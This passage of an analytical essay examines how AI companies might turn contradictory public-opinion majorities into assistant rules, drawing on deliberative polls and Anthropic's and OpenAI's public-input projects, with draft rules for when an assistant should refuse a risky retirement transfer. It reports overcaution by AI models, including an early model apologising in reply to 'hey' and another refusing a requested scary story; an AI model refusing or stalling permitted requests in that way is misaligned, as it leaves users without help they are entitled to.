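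Eight regional Deliberative Polls on electricity in the United States produced broadly similar results with different participants and only partly overlapping panels of experts, so a single persuasive speaker cannot explain the similarity. But the polls also used almost identical questionnaires, so any slant in the questions would have appeared in every one.

A company could have people who disagree write the materials together. As a check, it could also have each side write its own version and randomly assign each group one of the two versions. If support for a rule depends heavily on which version people read, the event hasn't produced a settled view.

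### When participants go home

A successful Deliberative Poll makes its participants less like the public they represent. Before the Manchester weekend, 20% of participants knew that Britain had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined, and afterward 58% did. The company's users will not have gone through a similar process, so a rule that makes sense to informed participants may look arbitrary to a user whose assistant has just refused an instruction.

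The effects might also fade, though the knowledge seems to last for a while. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* reports that participants in a Danish poll about the euro still had what they had learned three months later. When interviewers returned to the Manchester participants after about ten months, the participants knew more about politics in general than they had before the event. But people can remember the facts and still change their opinions, so the company should repeat its two items after a few months to see whether the participants' answers have held.

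If they haven't, the earlier opinion wasn't necessarily worse. A person can reach a sound judgment, forget the reasons for it and drift back to her first impression. But she will then be living with a rule for the assistant that she no longer agrees with.

### Is the remaining disagreement ambivalence?

Ambivalence is a possible explanation only when the same person still gives conflicting answers after deliberation. People who disagree with each other may all have firm views, some wanting the assistant to obey and others wanting it to refuse. A Deliberative Poll offers a test for ambivalence that an ordinary survey can't. If Alvarez and Brehm are right that information reduces uncertainty but not ambivalence, people who were only unsure should become more consistent, while ambivalent people may not.

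The company could give both items to participants and to a control group, before and after the event. Suppose the gap between the two results started at 26 points in both groups, and ended at 12 points among participants and 24 among the controls. The 12-point difference between the groups at the end would be the best estimate of the effect of deliberation. With 300 people in each group, chance could move that estimate by about 8 points in either direction, so the company could be fairly sure there was some effect but not how large it was. Part of the effect might also come from participants who noticed the conflict and wanted to look consistent.

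Not all participants who still contradicted themselves would be ambivalent, so the final questionnaire would also need matching stakes and a reversed statement, as in the tests above. The strongest evidence of ambivalence would come from people who understood both items, still gave conflicting answers, and told an interviewer that both values mattered too much to give up.

Even then, the deliberation may have caused the ambivalence. A participant who arrived thinking only about freedom might leave seeing good reasons for protection as well. Her answers would be less consistent, although she understood the problem better. Organizers who measured success by consistency would count her as a failure.

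### Should considered opinion count for more?

It often matters whether a company uses public opinion from before or after deliberation. On eight of the 13 issues that List and colleagues studied, the option that would have beaten every rival was different after deliberation.

The main argument for considered opinion is that it has held up against opposing arguments and good information. Fishkin, in a passage that Involve quotes, argues that this is true whether or not people change their minds. If participants still chose protection by 58% to 42% after hearing the best case for letting users decide, the company would have a much better reason to take that majority seriously, because nobody could dismiss it as a first reaction to the word "harm".

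The objection to relying on deliberative polls is that the informed public they are meant to represent doesn't exist. Users never chose the few hundred participants to decide for them. If most users would reject a rule today, they may reasonably object to a company justifying it by saying they would accept it after a weekend of deliberation. The company might reply that its own staff have even less claim to decide. That is a good reason to listen to the participants, but not to give them a veto over everyone else.

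Considered opinion seems to deserve more weight in judging whether a rule is good, and raw opinion in predicting how people will react to it. If most participants came to support refusing the transfer while most of the public still expected the assistant to obey, the company would know it had to explain the refusal and warn users in advance.

But deliberation can't give authority to an answer that still depends on the question format. If 65% of participants finished the weekend agreeing that the assistant should follow the user's wishes and 60% chose protection, both results would reflect the participants' considered opinions, and the company would still have two opposite rules.

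## What a specification should do with a contradictory result

AI companies have turned public input into rules for their models, but they have mostly avoided contradictory results by keeping only what nearly everyone supported. This leaves out the cases where a company most needs guidance. Hardly anyone objects to respecting users or to protecting them, but a rule is difficult to write only when the assistant can't do both.

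### A constitution written by vote

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned the votes into 75 principles and trained a language model on them.

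Polis sorted participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. The lowest score among statements included in the constitution was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). This method protects a minority from having rules forced on it, but it also favors statements that few people would dispute.

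Participants rated each statement on its own, choosing from three possible answers, so nobody had to give up one value for another. About 91% agreed that the AI should be as helpful to the user as possible, and about 94% agreed that it shouldn't cause harm to the user or anyone else. Both became principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, which does not rank them.

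Suppose a model trained on this constitution had to decide about the retirement transfer. One principle favors the response that "most respects human autonomy", which suggests making the transfer. Another favors the response least likely to let a person come to harm "through inaction", which suggests stopping it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model, and write that choosing between conflicting principles will need much more human input.

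The developers also influenced the balance during training. A grader model compared pairs of responses and picked the one that better fitted a principle, so a value with more principles could get more weight. At least five of the 75 principles are about preventing harm, while only two are about respecting human autonomy or not controlling people. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), early versions of the model were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for previous harmful responses. The developers fixed this by giving the harmlessness training data less weight. This was probably necessary, but it meant that Anthropic's staff set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, which the public had never voted on.

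Rules with exceptions also did badly. One participant proposed that the AI should not scare younger users "unless they ask". The proposal won 71% of the votes but scored only 0.49, well below the cutoff. The constitution's rule is to choose the response that is "least scary", with no exception. When the researchers asked the model trained on this constitution for a very scary story about death, it refused, while a model trained on Anthropic's own principles wrote one.

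### Opposite statements that both won

The votes that Huang and colleagues published include contradictory majorities. In each of these two pairs, most people who voted on a statement agreed with it:

| The AI should... | Agree | Disagree | Pass | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the common good above individual preferences or rights | 59% | 26% | 15% | 953 |
| Put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare | 57% | 24% | 18% | 131 |
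| Actively rectify historical injustices and systemic biases | 58% | 28% | 13% | 939 |
| Inform humans about past injustices and leave them to put things right | 75% | 13% | 12% | 76 |

The results for the less popular topics in the table come from few votes. With 131 votes, chance could move the 57% for individual liberty by about 8 points in either direction. But among people who didn't pass, 69% agreed with putting the common good first and 70% agreed with putting liberty first, so the contradiction is unlikely to be due to chance.

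Acquiescence probably doesn't explain all of it. The two figures add up to 139%, so in the simple model used for the crime experiment, at least 39% of voters would have to agree with anything, more than twice the 16% in that experiment. Each statement also contains an appealing phrase, "common good" in one and "individual liberty" in the other, and some people may have voted for the phrase without thinking about what it would override. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement, and they cast 34 on average, so many may have been hurrying. Polis also doesn't assign statements at random, so the people who voted on one may have differed from those who voted on the other.

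The researchers left both statements about liberty and the common good out of the constitution, citing a lack of consensus across the two groups. But majorities of both groups supported putting the common good first (57% and 62%), and majorities of both also supported putting liberty first (56% and 58%). The contradiction was within each group's answers rather than between the groups. Omitting both statements avoided an impossible instruction, but it also left the model with no guidance on conflicts between liberty and the common good.

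Huang and colleagues take the generally lopsided votes as a sign that people tend to agree on how chatbots should behave. The votes do show broad agreement about which qualities a chatbot should have, but they are much weaker evidence of whether people would agree when those qualities conflict.

Two statements about obedience are closer to the assistant example. 72% agreed that the AI should be obedient to the user, and 80% agreed that it should not have to listen to users who endorse something terrible, such as pedophilia, though neither statement reached the cutoff. These majorities don't conflict if people want obedience with an exception.

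### Ranking whole responses

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank specific responses instead of judging abstract statements. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the best response, ranked four responses to each prompt, and explained their choices. The researchers had designed three of the four responses to represent different views of how an AI should answer.

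This is a forced choice, but it gives participants more detail than the company's. A response to the woman with retirement savings could include a warning, a question or a partial refusal, and participants would see how the assistant balanced the two values. But someone then has to work out the general rule behind a ranking. A person might prefer a response for its politeness, and the company might mistake this for a preference about autonomy.

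To compare participants' rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

Given the 80% agreement, the Spec is probably not far from what these participants wanted, but the figure measures agreement with a model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading, so the model might have agreed with participants partly because it had already learned what people like. The average can also hide disagreement on the hard prompts, which matter most here. If participants and the model agreed on every easy prompt and on half of the hard ones, the average would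 be 80% when 40% of the prompts were hard (0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50%).

OpenAI then considered changes to the Spec. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by an AI consultancy, lists three of the outcomes:

| Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever its topic, unless it exploits characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them | Adopted |
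| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Rejected because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI has done more research and product work |

LLMBase, a site that covers AI models, points out that participants may not have been able to weigh every safety concern during a short ranking task. This is a fair defense of OpenAI's decision on tailored political content. Judging a single campaign message is a different task from writing a rule that covers millions of them, so the participants and the company could both have been right.

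But OpenAI settled the difference itself. It could have told participants about the risk of mass targeting and asked them again, which would have shown whether they had overlooked the risk or thought it worth taking. OpenAI also did not check its final proposals with participants, and it acknowledges that participants judged behavior without weighing trade-offs between principles. The project focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research.

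### Public opinion in current specifications

Neither company lets a public vote decide what goes into its current specification. Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026, which mainly explains the values and judgment it wants Claude to have. When a legal activity would endanger only the user, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favor her autonomy. Its Public Record shows that the company still surveys the public on a large scale, but it has not committed to following the results.

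In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the other four are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits that remain. This chain of command does not include public opinion. "Human intent" here means what a particular person wants from the model, which can differ from what most people think the model should do for that person.

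The public has an advisory role, and OpenAI decides how much influence public opinion has on the document. In March 2026, OpenAI described collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms it was investing in to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

Two of the five values also conflict in the assistant example. OpenAI wants its models to strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves and to consider the foreseeable consequences of what they do. A poll that asked about these values one at a time would probably find a majority for each, but OpenAI would learn little from it about the retirement transfer.

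### Authority, evidence or check

How much a contradictory result should matter depends on why a company consults the public. If majorities have authority, the company should follow them because the people affected by a rule are entitled to decide it. If they are evidence of what people value, the company should learn from them but can weigh them against other evidence. If they are a check, the company writes the rules but has to justify itself when most people object.

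A contradictory result most damages the idea of authority, because the company can't obey both majorities. Countries avoid this difficulty in referendums by fixing one question in advance and telling voters that the answer will count. A company could do the same, but whoever chose the question would then hold much of the authority. The respondents would also have to represent the people affected. The participants in Anthropic's project were all American, and OpenAI's all had to read English, although both companies have users around the world. Huang and colleagues avoid claiming that their participants expressed the will of the American public.

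A different defense of public input relies on fairness. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair instead of trying to program the true moral theory. People who disagree about a rule may still accept it if the process gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. By this standard, a contradictory result is a sign that the process may be unfair. If the format of a question can decide the outcome, one side has an advantage unrelated to its arguments or to how many people support it.

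For a company that treats majorities as evidence, the two results are less of a crisis. What matters is how likely each result would have been if the public wanted something else. Suppose the company starts out thinking it equally likely that most people, on reflection, would want the assistant to refuse the transfer or to make it. It expects a forced choice that mentions "protecting the user from harm" to produce a majority for protection 90% of the time if most people want refusal, and 60% of the time if they don't. After seeing that majority, the company should put the probability that most people want refusal at

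0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%,

which is only slightly higher than before. If a more even-handed question would produce a false majority only 20% of the time, the same result would raise the probability to about 82% (0.9 / 1.1). A result is worth more when it could easily have gone the other way.

A check has a different weakness. When both rules have majority support, a company can write whichever it prefers and say that the public agrees. It could even commission two questions, hoping for opposite answers. A check only works if the company has to respond to the majority that opposes its choice. If it wants the assistant to obey, it should explain to the 58% why obedience is worth the harm. If it wants the assistant to refuse, it should explain to the 68% why their wishes don't settle the matter.

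Treating majorities as evidence and as a check seems more defensible than giving them authority, at least while a company chooses the questions, the respondents and the alternatives. It also fits OpenAI's approach of adopting some of the public's preferences and giving reasons for rejecting others. But if most people opposed a rule under every reasonable wording of the question, the company would need a very good reason to keep it.

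### Matching the treatment to the cause

Once a company has run tests to find out why its two results conflict, it can treat each cause differently:

| Likely cause | What to do with the survey | What to put in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Simplify the items and measure again | A temporary default, with no claim of public support |
| Ambivalence | Ask about cases with different stakes | A rule with conditions, or a setting that users control |
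| Faulty format | Replace the question | Nothing that depends on the old result |
| Different questions | Find out what each answer was about | One answer as a value and the other as a priority |

If the answers are mostly noise, the company shouldn't write a rule and present it as the public's view. The assistant will still have to respond when someone asks it to move her savings, so the company needs a temporary default, preferably one that avoids outcomes nobody can undo. For example, the assistant could ask the user to confirm the transfer the next day. Waiting can also hurt the user, because prices can change overnight, so the company should set a date for measuring opinion again.

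If the public is ambivalent, the specification should use a conditional rule like the one described earlier, or a setting that lets each user decide. OpenAI says it invests in personalization because no single set of behaviors will suit everyone. Someone who worries about her own impulsiveness could ask the assistant to hold any transfer above $10,000 for a day. If she can switch the setting off immediately, it will give her little protection when she most needs it, so turning it off could also take a day.

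Settings work best when they could harm only the person who chose them. A user shouldn't be able to choose a setting that lets the assistant help her defraud her neighbor. A specification also still needs a general policy, because many people never change their settings. In the earlier example of an internet company's data policy, 25% of customers accepted whatever the default was.

If the question format is at fault, the company should drop the result, even if the result supports what the company wants. Averaging it with the result from a good question would still leave half of the error. The company should also correct any public claim it based on the dropped result, such as a statement that "two thirds of people" support its rule.

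If the two questions asked about different things, a specification can use both results but has to keep them separate. The 68% supports a statement of value, that the user's wishes count even when the assistant thinks she is mistaken. The 58% supports a statement of priority, that preventing harm can outweigh those wishes. A company makes a mistake when it treats a value as a priority, for example by turning "respect the user's wishes", which is compatible with many other values, into "always follow the user's wishes", which overrides them.

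A company will usually find that a contradictory result has several causes. In the invented test results given earlier, missing information about stakes and alternatives explained most of the gap, and acquiescence explained only a little. A company with those results should correct for acquiescence, but put most of its effort into finding out which stakes change people's minds.

### Two draft rules

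For the assistant example, the company could write one rule for minor harms and another for grave ones. The rule for minor harms could be:

> When a user asks for something lawful that mainly affects herself, do it, even if you think she is making a mistake. If you expect a small or reversible loss, you may mention it once. Do not delay or quietly do something else.

For grave harms, it could be:

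> When you have good evidence that an action will probably cause the user a serious loss she cannot recover, such as losing most of her retirement savings, do not carry it out. Tell her that you are declining, explain the loss you expect, and offer a safer way to reach her goal. Do not try to stop her from acting without you.

For losses between these extremes, the assistant could explain the danger and ask the user to confirm.

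Both rules can follow from one set of values. Suppose *q* is the probability that the assistant is right about the danger, *L* is the loss it would prevent, and *B* is the cost of blocking an action that would have turned out well. Let *A* be the cost of overruling the user at all, which she bears whether or not the assistant is right. Refusing is better if the expected loss prevented exceeds the expected costs:

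*qL* > (1 − *q*)*B* + *A*,

which gives

*q* > (*A* + *B*)/(*L* + *B*).

Suppose *B* is 1 and *A* is 2. For a grave loss of 5, the assistant should refuse if it is more than 50% sure, since (2 + 1)/(5 + 1) = 0.5. For a minor loss of 1, it should never refuse, because it would have to be more than 150% sure. If overruling someone did no harm in itself (*A* = 0), the assistant would need to be only about 17% sure before refusing in the grave case. The value people place on autonomy therefore matters even in the rule that ends in a refusal.

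Nobody can measure these losses precisely, but the formula shows that the company's survey left out how often the assistant is wrong about harm. A respondent who chooses "protecting the user from harm" may assume that the assistant is right. If it is wrong in 40 of every 100 cases where it refuses, the public should know this before endorsing the rule.

The company could find the line between minor and grave by asking about the same transfer with different losses. Suppose 10% of people want the assistant to refuse when the user would probably lose 5% of her savings, 28% when she would lose 20%, 52% when she would lose half, and 70% when she would lose nearly everything. The majority switches to favoring refusal at a loss somewhere just below half her savings. But with 1,000 respondents, 52% is too close to 50% to establish a majority, so the company would still have to decide exactly where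 to draw the line.

The survey results support some parts of the draft better than others. The 68% result supports following the user's wishes in ordinary disagreements. The 58% result supports protection, and in the invented matched questions, a majority also favored refusing the transfer. But neither original item mentioned a safer alternative or the user's freedom to act on her own. In Anthropic's 2023 vote, people split 103 to 101 on whether an AI should avoid giving economic or financial advice at all, so even the warning might be controversial.

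The company should therefore show people the finished draft, which OpenAI did not do with its proposals. It could ask one group to rate the rule for grave harms and another to choose between that rule and a serious alternative, such as warning the user, waiting a day and then complying. If the rule won a majority both ways, the company could claim public support without relying on a question that favored the rule. If the alternative won, the company should consider adopting it, since many people who chose protection in the original survey might have preferred it if it had been offered.

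### Who controls the wording?

A critic could object that all this still leaves the company in charge, because whoever words the question controls the result. TechNet's poll and the Institute for Family Studies' poll on preemption show that this concern is serious. Participants in Anthropic's project had more control than most respondents because they could write their own statements, and they submitted 1,127. But only 275 remained after moderation, and the constitution contains only 75 principles. The researchers also wrote 21 statements to start the voting, including both statements about liberty and the common good.

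Even the cutoff depended on the developers. Huang and colleagues set it so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. This was a reasonable way to make the two documents comparable for an experiment. But a statement that the AI should go along with conversations "without filter" made the cut with a score of 0.73, while one that AI "should be controlled and have limits" missed it with 0.718. If Anthropic's list had been slightly longer, the public's constitution could have included both.

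The best reply is to stop the company from choosing after it sees the results. It could write several versions of each question, invite critics to write some of them, and publish the questions and the planned analysis before collecting any answers (preregistration). It would then have to publish every result.

Suppose the public is evenly divided on the company's favorite rule, and wording shifts a survey result up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 7 points. A single wording has about a 16% chance of showing at least 57% support. If the company tries five unrelated wordings and publishes only the best result, the chance rises to about 58% (1 − 0.84⁵). If it has to publish all five, readers will usually see results on both sides of 50%.

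The company could promise to claim majority support only if all five wordings show it. An evenly divided public would pass this test about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), but a public with a true majority of 57% would also fail it more than half the time. The company would do better to report the whole range of results and say which ones support its rule.

Preregistration can't stop a company from choosing a convenient topic or leaving out an alternative that nobody thought to suggest. Publishing the data helps, because outsiders can then look for problems the researchers missed. Outsiders can see the contradictory majorities in Anthropic's project only because the researchers released the votes.

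### How much is left to the model?

Another objection is that a conditional rule only moves the decision from the public to the model. The draft rules depend on words such as "serious", "probably" and "good evidence". The company may have asked thousands of people about the user's savings, but the assistant will decide in each conversation whether the danger is serious.

A fixed limit would leave less to the model's judgment, but it would also produce bad decisions. If the assistant refused any transfer of more than half of a user's savings, the user could get around the limit by making two smaller transfers. The assistant would also refuse to help someone whose savings account holds only a small part of her wealth. Every workable rule needs some judgment, but a rule with conditions still gives the model more guidance than a list of 75 principles with no order of priority.

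The company can narrow the remaining choice with examples, as long as they include difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's specification have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. An example in which an assistant refuses to empty a confused user's account on a stranger's instructions teaches it very little about what to do when a healthy adult understands the risk and wants to take it anyway.

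Public input is especially useful here because a survey can show where people's judgments change. The company could write examples just on either side of that point and explain why the answers differ. It could then test the model on cases it hasn't seen and compare its decisions with those of a new sample of people. If the model refuses a transfer that most people would make, the company would know that the model had misread the rule or that the rule was badly written.

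This reply has limits. OpenAI warns that a specification always leaves some things open, and that its measure of agreement with the Spec would change depending on which model interpreted the Spec. A company would therefore have to repeat its tests whenever it released a new model. It also can't test every situation in advance. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. The more often such situations arise, the less any survey majority can settle what the assistant does.
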